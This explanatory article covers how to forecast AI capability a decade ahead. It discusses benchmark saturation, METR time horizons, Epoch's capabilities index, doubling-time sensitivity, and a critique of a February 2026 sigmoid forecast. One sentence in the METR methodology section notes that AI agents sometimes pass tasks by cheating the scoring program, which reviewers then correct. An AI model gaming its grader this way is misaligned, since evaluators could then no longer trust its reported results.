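# Forecasting AI capability ten years ahead, and when to assume that progress will stall

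## What a ten-year forecast of AI capability involves

A ten-year forecast of AI capability made in late 2026 estimates what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do in about 2036. Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories plan around such forecasts, which disagree widely. Most forecasts start from the scores of AI systems on standard tests and the amount of computation that developers use to build those systems. Both have grown quickly and steadily, which encourages forecasters to extend the trends, although the record of the best-known capability measure begins in 2019 and is shorter than the ten years being forecast.

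### The basic terms

*Capability* means what an AI system can do when given a task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) writing a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The same job would take one person many weeks or months. Capability does not include whether anyone uses the compiler or earns money from it.

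A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. FrontierMath Tier 4, run by the research group Epoch AI, has 48 extremely hard mathematics problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of them, or 13%.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers so that its outputs improve. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If that trend continues, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025.

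*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods and data that gives the same capability for less compute. If a new method matches last year's score with half the operations, the developer gains as much as it would from doubling its compute. The usual example is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Much of its value came from letting developers use far more compute, so it also shows why algorithmic progress and compute are hard to separate.

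A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and data. The simplest form is E = a·C^(−b), where E is the error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. If b is 0.05, every doubling of compute cuts the error by about 3.4%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that such laws have held over several powers of ten. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and researchers checked it. The formula predicts only error, so forecasting a new ability from it takes a further argument.

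Another common measure is an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimates it from success rates on software tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the time horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and that of GPT-5 (2025) at about three hours, a roughly 5,400-fold rise. These figures are how long the tasks take a skilled person; the AI system usually finishes much sooner.

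### Saturation, slowdown, stall and slow adoption

People who say AI is "hitting a wall" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The mildest is that a benchmark has *saturated*, meaning that the best systems all score too high for it to tell them apart. This happened quickly with FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, then Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and the September 2026 announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. Scores must now level off because the test has run out of problems, though there is more mathematics to solve. The same announcement credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems, which a 48-problem test can't measure. Time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but in practice it is also limited by the tasks available. Since May 2026, METR's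 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set has too few longer tasks.

A *slowdown* is a lasting fall in the growth rate of a stated measure of capability. Growth can still be fast after a slowdown. If time horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months, then went back to doubling every seven months and stayed there, that would be a slowdown, but horizons would still more than triple each year. The measure has to be stated because different measures can show different trends. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures and found it in three, with no clear acceleration in the fourth. The three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train against it. The fourth also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change there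 would have been hard to detect. A claim that "AI" has sped up or slowed down is nearly impossible to check unless it names a measure.

A *stall* is a much stronger claim than a slowdown, because it means that growth in the measure falls to about zero and stays there for years. A forecaster who expects a stall from 2028 must expect the best system of, say, 2033 to be hardly more capable than the best of 2028. Doubts about whether growth can keep its present speed are not enough to support that forecast. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has separate scenarios for "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows".

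The fourth claim is about the economy. Capability can rise for years before it affects productivity or employment, so Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, in which a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes measurably. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well spread faster, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the stages still have to be predicted separately. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

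The wording of the question alone can move an answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic effects of AI will take decades because methods, applications and adoption each move at their own pace. They do not forecast a stall, since the world they describe contains AI far more advanced than that of 2025.

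### What compounding does in ten years

If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, the number of doublings in ten years is 120 months divided by the doubling time, and total growth is two raised to that number. The hard part is choosing the doubling time. METR (2026) restates its original finding that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

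The table starts from those 27 hours and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. It also includes a doubling time of 14 months, which would be progress at half the long-run speed, and two doubling times that are 10% shorter and 10% longer than seven months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth in ten years | Time horizon in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 8.6 | 380-fold | 5 working years |
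| 7.7 months | 15.6 | 49,000-fold | 660 working years |
| 7 months | 17.1 | 145,000-fold | 2,000 working years |
| 6.3 months | 19.0 | 540,000-fold | 7,300 working years |
| 3.6 months | 33.3 | roughly 10 billion-fold | over 100 million working years |

The two published rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 75,000. Even a small error in the rate changes a ten-year forecast substantially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size is small for most purposes, but over a decade, a doubling time 10% longer than seven months gives 49,000-fold growth, while one 10% shorter gives 540,000-fold.

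An error in the level of the trend, meaning how good today's best model is, affects a ten-year forecast far less than an error in the slope. The same reanalysis found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at a seven-month doubling time it would shift the forecast dates by only about eight months.

The disagreement looks smaller when the forecast is a date. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI systems would need a little over five years to reach the level that the seven-month trend reaches in ten. People can plan around that difference more easily than around the difference between a 145,000-fold and a 10 billion-fold increase over ten years.

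All of this assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and nobody knows whether it will. There is a reasonable argument that it should shrink. An AI system that could do anything a person can do would have no upper limit on its horizon, and exponential growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a single parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Changing that parameter alone moves the model's predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating the parameter.

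Forecasts can be unreliable even one year ahead. In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newly released model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra had raised the year-end forecast to over 100 hours. The 27-hour figure from November is based on a different set of tasks, so it can't be used to determine which forecast was better.

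The time horizon of 2,000 working years in the last column of the table probably has no definite meaning. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra doubts that many tasks are year-long in this sense, since teams break big projects into parts and work on them side by side; a mathematician stuck on one conjecture for a year may be a rare example. Even a three-year horizon is ambiguous. It could mean that an AI system can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two.

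The doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A figure like 10 billion-fold is therefore better read as a sign that the forecast has left the range where the measure is meaningful, not as a quantity of ability. A forecast on the seven-month trend also leaves that range well before 2036.

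### Kinds of forecast, and the order of the work

Forecasters use four main methods. Epoch AI and METR extrapolate trends, assuming that past growth will continue unless they see a reason for it to change. Other forecasters build models that project compute, spending and research effort, and derive capability from them. The most influential of these, Cotra's 2020 model for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a median date for AGI of around 2050, and later analysts who used it with newer data got central estimates around 2030. A third method is to collect expert judgement through surveys of AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and crowd platforms such as Metaculus. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median Metaculus date for a fairly undemanding version of AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. The fourth method is to write scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios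 2030* and work by the OECD describe several paths so that planners can prepare for each.

Trend extrapolation can only forecast abilities that already show a trend, and this limitation matters more in longer forecasts. Epoch AI acknowledged this in 2025 and gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem unaided, which AI did not yet get better at with scale. About a year later, AI was helping to solve open problems in mathematics. A forecast that covered only the benchmarks already improving in 2025 would have missed this, which is why Epoch AI called its own projection a minimum.

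The steps of a ten-year forecast have a natural order, whatever the method. The forecaster first picks a measure that will still be meaningful at values far above today's, fits a trend to its past values, and works out how wrong the slope could be. They then estimate how much computing power, money, energy and data developers can plausibly have by the mid-2030s, and how much capability those inputs would produce. Once they have a projection, they decide whether to assume that the trend will break, and on what grounds. Finally, they combine the evidence into probabilities and write them down precisely enough that someone in 2036 can check them.

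## Choosing a measure of capability that can be extended over ten years

A benchmark score cannot be extended over ten years because it cannot rise above 100%. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is 98%, which leaves two percentage points for the next decade's progress. Benchmark scores also fail to distinguish between models near either end of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, although o3 is the better model.

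Rising scores are also a misleading measure of the speed of progress, because they tend to follow a sigmoid. On a standard logistic curve, a one-unit gain in ability adds about 7 points to a score near the bottom, 24 points in the middle and 7 again near the top. A forecaster who extends the trend in scores will therefore expect too much if the trend comes from the steep middle of the curve and too little if it comes from the bottom.

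A ten-year forecast needs a scale with no upper limit. METR has built one that measures tasks by how long they take people to complete, and Epoch AI has built one by statistically linking many benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. These people are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

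An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff look for passes that the agent got by cheating the scoring program, and correct the marks. They then fit a logistic curve to the agent's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, and the first logarithm is natural. The constant a is higher for more capable agents, and b is how much the log odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. The left side is then zero, so log2(t) = a/b. At the 80% time horizon, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so log2(t) = (a − 1.39)/b.

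Suppose an invented agent makes 40 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths, with these results:

| Task length | log2 of length in hours | Successes out of 40 | log(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 36 | 2.20 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 27 | 0.73 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 13 | −0.73 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | −2.20 |

The last column falls by about 0.73 per doubling of length, so b is 0.73. It crosses zero midway between the one-hour and four-hour rows, where log2(t) is 1. That makes a also 0.73 and the 50% horizon two hours. For 80% success, log2(t) is (0.73 − 1.39)/0.73, or about −0.9, which gives a horizon of 32 minutes.

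A better agent with the same b and a four-hour horizon would pass about 95%, 81%, 50% and 19% of the attempts in the four rows. Doubling the horizon thus means doing moderately better on tasks of every length. The method would have trouble with an agent that passed nearly everything, including the 16-hour tasks, because its 50% point would lie beyond the longest task and the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

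An AI system with a 50% horizon of two hours can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others, because length is only one of the things that make a task hard for it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

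The horizon doesn't measure how much of anyone's job an AI system can do, either. METR says its chart doesn't imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though people share it online with that suggestion, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

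### How new tasks changed the trend

METR revised its task set in January 2026 and again in November. The January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks made estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the other 26.

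The revision also changed the estimated rate of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, from 109 days to 89. Most of the change came from the tasks, because the models were largely the same. On the new tasks, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over ten years, a doubling time of 131 days gives more than 50 times as much growth as one of 165 days.

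The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days in both calculations. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old time horizons both times.

The 3.6-month doubling time and 27-hour horizon reported by Kinniment and colleagues come from the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and that models remain weaker on work that needs judgement. In March, Cotra, who works at METR, had doubted that colleagues could build software tasks hard enough to keep challenging models until the end of the year. The update postponed that problem, but it will recur over the period of a ten-year forecast.

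Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With two people per task, 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours, or 100 working years, and collecting the results would take at least a year. METR can extend the scale by estimating how long such tasks take, but the horizon would then depend more on those estimates and less on measured times.

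### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's index uses existing tests. It is based on item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. An examiner can use these methods to compare two students who took different tests, as long as enough other students took both.

Ho and colleagues treat AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Their formula is

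score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

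The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. If we added five to all the capabilities and difficulties, or doubled them and halved every α, the predicted scores would stay the same. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a hypothetical benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 3, it would predict 20% and 41%. The index can therefore keep rising after WinoGrande saturates, as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks.

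The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend for three years from late 2025 gave about 4.4 units for October 2028, an advance three times as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To make this easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts the index into a METR time horizon. The resulting horizon for 2028 was 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

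The 17 weeks make sense only as calendar weeks that count every hour of day and night. At exactly 4.4 units, the published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. Seventeen working weeks would be 680 hours, about a third of what the formula gives.

The two measures agree fairly well where they overlap. The index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to test. The index also did reasonably well in a backtest. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

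A single number hides differences between models, though. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and some do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The scores also depend on which benchmarks are included, and Ho and colleagues think that theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them, and these estimates are probably somewhat too high. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and updates it as new results arrive.

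A third option, prediction error on a fixed text, doesn't depend on a supply of hard tasks as the other two measures do. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The company measured each model's log-perplexity, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text, on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Using a fixed text makes the figures easy to compare across years, but nobody can say what an AI system will be able to do once its log-perplexity has fallen by another 0.1. The figures also cover only one company. Prediction error is therefore useful for checking whether progress has changed speed, but much less useful for describing what AI systems will be able to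 do in 2036.

### How well the measures hold up

A time horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, whose reanalysis showed that equal jumps in horizon can differ in difficulty, replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. In their fit, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, and it rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did. Predictions improved mostly for GPT-4-era systems, which have horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. The flat stretch therefore casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on recent horizons. But there may be another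 flat or steep stretch among tasks that take weeks, and researchers can't check for one until such tasks are built.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are slightly wrong. That would make it more useful for judging whether progress is continuing than for judging what a "2,000-hour" system could do. Human time is also a poor predictor of AI success on some other kinds of work. METR found little connection between the two on tasks that involve understanding video, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

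The human times are another source of error. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that slower people fail can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which found doubling times much more reliable than individual horizons, included the failed attempts, and this raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The slope could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but the available data can't show whether it did. The long tasks would then have times that are too short relative to the easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

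Joining results from old and new versions of a test causes larger errors in a ten-year forecast than in a shorter one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both its original and its January 2026 tasks. If the new tasks had changed every time horizon by the same factor, one doubling on the old scale would equal one doubling on the new. Costa estimated that it equals 1.206 doublings (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would then become about 5.8 months on the new ones, with no change in the AI systems. Seven systems are too few to settle the size of the effect. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

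The choice of scale can matter even more. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the log(p/(1 − p)) scale, a gain on MMLU corresponded to a gain of about the same size on MMLU-Pro (a ratio of 0.976). The ratio was 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the scores. An analyst who joins the two tests has to choose a scale, and that choice changes the measured rate of progress.

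Costa's audit covers 62 selected AI systems, and only seven of them have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the weights private) have no compute estimate, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, has a METR horizon. Forecasts of time horizons from training compute therefore rest on a handful of cases. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, so a flaw in its method could affect most of the evidence.

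Both measures hold up less well when compared with real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting index scores into hours. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would equal five doublings, or about three years on the seven-month trend. Naam argues that it is growing, which would be more serious, because progress on real work would then have a longer doubling time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects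 of an employee.

### Whether capability has a unit

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, whereas every degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" need such a scale. Benchmark scores, time horizons and index points measure things related to capability, but equal gains on any of them may reflect very unequal gains in what a system can do. For example, going from 0% to 5% at making scientific breakthroughs would matter far more than going from 90% to 95%.

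The recent data support Lewis. Time horizons have lately grown about twice as fast as their earlier trend, while OpenAI's prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as its earlier trend. Neither number measures the true acceleration of AI, which may not exist.

A forecaster who accepts all this can still forecast dates, because that requires only an ordering. Lewis agrees in *General capability* that scores still roughly rank models, since a model with a higher score is usually better at the underlying skill. The date when an AI system first does a job that takes a skilled person a month is the same whether the forecaster plots hours, logarithms of hours or index points. A rough rate of progress helps to estimate that date, even if its units have no deeper meaning.

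Ranking models by capability is also enough to identify a stall. If no new model beats the best old one for years on tests that still have room for improvement, progress on those tests has stopped, whatever the scale. But whether progress is slowing down can depend on the scale. For example, a time horizon that doubles every seven months speeds up when measured in hours, grows steadily when measured in doublings, and slows down on a scale that compresses high values even more. Someone who predicts a slowdown therefore has to defend their choice of scale.

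### Rules for choosing and joining measures

The forecast should specify the measure's version, kind of task and success rate, because another person can't check a forecast of "AI capability". "The 50% time horizon on METR's January 2026 software tasks" is specific enough to check. The measure should also match the decision. A company that plans to let agents work unsupervised needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one, preferably measured on its own kind of work.

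The forecaster should then find the longest or hardest tasks for which data exist, and treat any forecast beyond them as a different kind of claim. On METR's scale, that limit is now around a few days of human work. For later years, it is safer to describe a job and predict the year in which an AI system will first do it, such as completing a project that would take one engineer six months. Converting one measure into another makes sense only within the range where both have data.

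Using two measures is better than using one if they rest on different evidence. The evidence behind the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index is partly different, but both are weighted towards tasks that a computer can grade, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

When a test changes, somebody has to run the same models on the old and new versions, choosing models that cover the whole range of scores. The forecaster can then plot the new results against the old and measure the slope. If the slope is 1, the new version only shifts the trend up or down. Otherwise it changes the doubling time, and the forecast should include the uncertainty in the slope. With Costa's interval for the slope, a seven-month doubling time becomes anything from 5.0 to 6.9 months. Over ten years, growth differs about 80-fold between the two ends of that range.

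If too few models have taken both versions, it is better to start a new series than to extend the old one. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 should be the first point of a new series until METR or someone else publishes enough overlapping results. The new series will be short, so its slope will be uncertain for a year or two. Joining the two series would give a longer line, but part of its slope would come from the change of tasks.

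## Fitting the trend and setting its margin of error

A forecaster with a series of measurements has to choose what kind of curve to fit to it. The usual candidates can look almost identical over the years with data but give very different forecasts for 2036.

### The candidate curves

In the formulas below, h is the time horizon, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates.

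| Curve | Formula | What happens to the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | h = a + bt | Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before |
| Exponential | h = a·2^(t/d) | It stays at d |
| Sigmoid | h = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0))) | It is nearly constant at first, then lengthens without limit as h approaches the ceiling L |
| Hyperbolic | h = a/(T − t) | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and h becomes infinite at date T |

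In the sigmoid, t0 is the date of the inflection point, where h is half of L. The hyperbolic curve is one of several that grow faster than an exponential. A gentler one is log h = a + bt + ct² with c above zero, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking but h stays finite.

METR's chart plots log h, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in hours. METR fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It rejected the sigmoid because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

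To see how large this effect is, suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and quadruples every year. A sigmoid with ceiling L that starts out nearly the same way is E/(1 + E/L), where E is the value of the exponential. The table compares the exponential with sigmoids whose ceilings are 40 hours and 4,000 hours.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 40 hours | Ceiling of 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
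| 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 4 | 4.3 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 6 | 68 hours | 25 hours | 67 hours |
| 8 | 1,090 hours | 39 hours | 860 hours |
| 10 | 17,500 hours | 40 hours | 3,300 hours |

In year 4, the two sigmoids differ by about 10%, although one ceiling is 100 times the other. According to METR (2026), the confidence interval around a measured horizon often extends a factor of two in each direction. An analyst in year 4 therefore couldn't tell the three curves apart, and a small change in the last measurement would move the best-fitting ceiling from one value to the other.

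The real data have the same problem. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes for the growth of ability to the results from METR's January 2026 tasks, and all four fitted about equally well. Steady exponential growth gave a 125-year time horizon in mid-2032, while a shrinking doubling time gave one in late 2029. Growth with a ceiling almost never reached a horizon of even one month. A METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth, but refitting with the older data left only small differences in fit.

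Data can sometimes rule out a curve, for example when the points fall on one side of it for long stretches instead of scattering randomly around it. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* applies this check to exponentials that the management professor Ethan Mollick had fitted to benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the curve ran above the scores of all eight of the latest models. On GDPval, a test of professional work, the exponential fitted five points closely but would have passed 100% in April 2026. The criticism is right about those curves, but these benchmarks will saturate whatever happens to capability, so a sigmoid's better fit is not evidence that capability growth will slow.

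### The sigmoid forecast of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 9 February 2026) is the best-known attempt to find a ceiling in METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons and release dates of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this account growth had already begun to flatten. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data put the inflection point far in the future.

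They also proposed an explanation. They treated the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own sigmoid over time. γ1 and γ2 are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

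To compare the curves, they squared each curve's errors against the 15 measured horizons and averaged them. These averages must be in minutes squared, since none of the horizons reached three hours.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in the horizon | 27 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | Probability of the observed passes and fails | 204 |
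| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | Probability of the observed passes and fails | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Probability of the observed passes and fails | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid has the smallest error, but it is the only curve whose constants were chosen to make that error small. It also has three constants, while METR's curve has two, and all the errors were measured on the same data used to fit the curves. The two models built from exponentials have errors of 340 and 2,875, so the fitting method clearly matters a lot. Ge and colleagues themselves say the comparison isn't fair.

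Measuring errors in minutes also gives the latest models nearly all the influence on the fit. A curve that gives double the right value is off by about two seconds for GPT-2 and about 137 minutes for GPT-5. When the errors are squared, the one for GPT-5 counts about 17 million times as much. If the errors are measured in logarithms, they count equally, which is more sensible because the uncertainty in a measured horizon is roughly proportional to its size.

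The sigmoid was therefore mostly a fit to the last eight models, released within 14 months of each other. Plotted in minutes, their horizons rise in a roughly straight line, like the middle of a sigmoid. On a logarithmic scale, the same models continue a trend that goes back to 2019.

Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but it is easy to estimate, because a sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, here June 2025. The best models on either side of that date were o3, with a horizon of about an hour and a half, and Grok 4, with a horizon of just under two hours. The ceiling must then be about 3.4 hours.

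METR had already published a higher figure in December 2025, when it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, though the lower end of the interval was below two hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, it added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate was three and a half times the ceiling, and the lower end of the interval was also above it.

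The comparison makes the sigmoid look slightly worse than it should, because METR had changed its tasks in between. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about 5.3 hours, at the bottom of the interval. The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower it by up to 35%, and that leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower it to seven hours and 11 minutes. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success cut the estimate to nine hours, even though it improved the model's results, because it made the fitted curve steeper.

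None of these changes alone brings the horizon down to the ceiling, and the raw results also suggest that the horizon is above it. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Kinniment and colleagues then found even faster growth in November, after the date when the two-part model was supposed to level off.

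The seven-month exponential also did badly. Starting from five hours for Opus 4.5, it would have predicted a little over six hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That is within the interval for Opus 4.6 but only about half the central estimate. In this case, growth sped up, although the sigmoid had predicted that it would slow.

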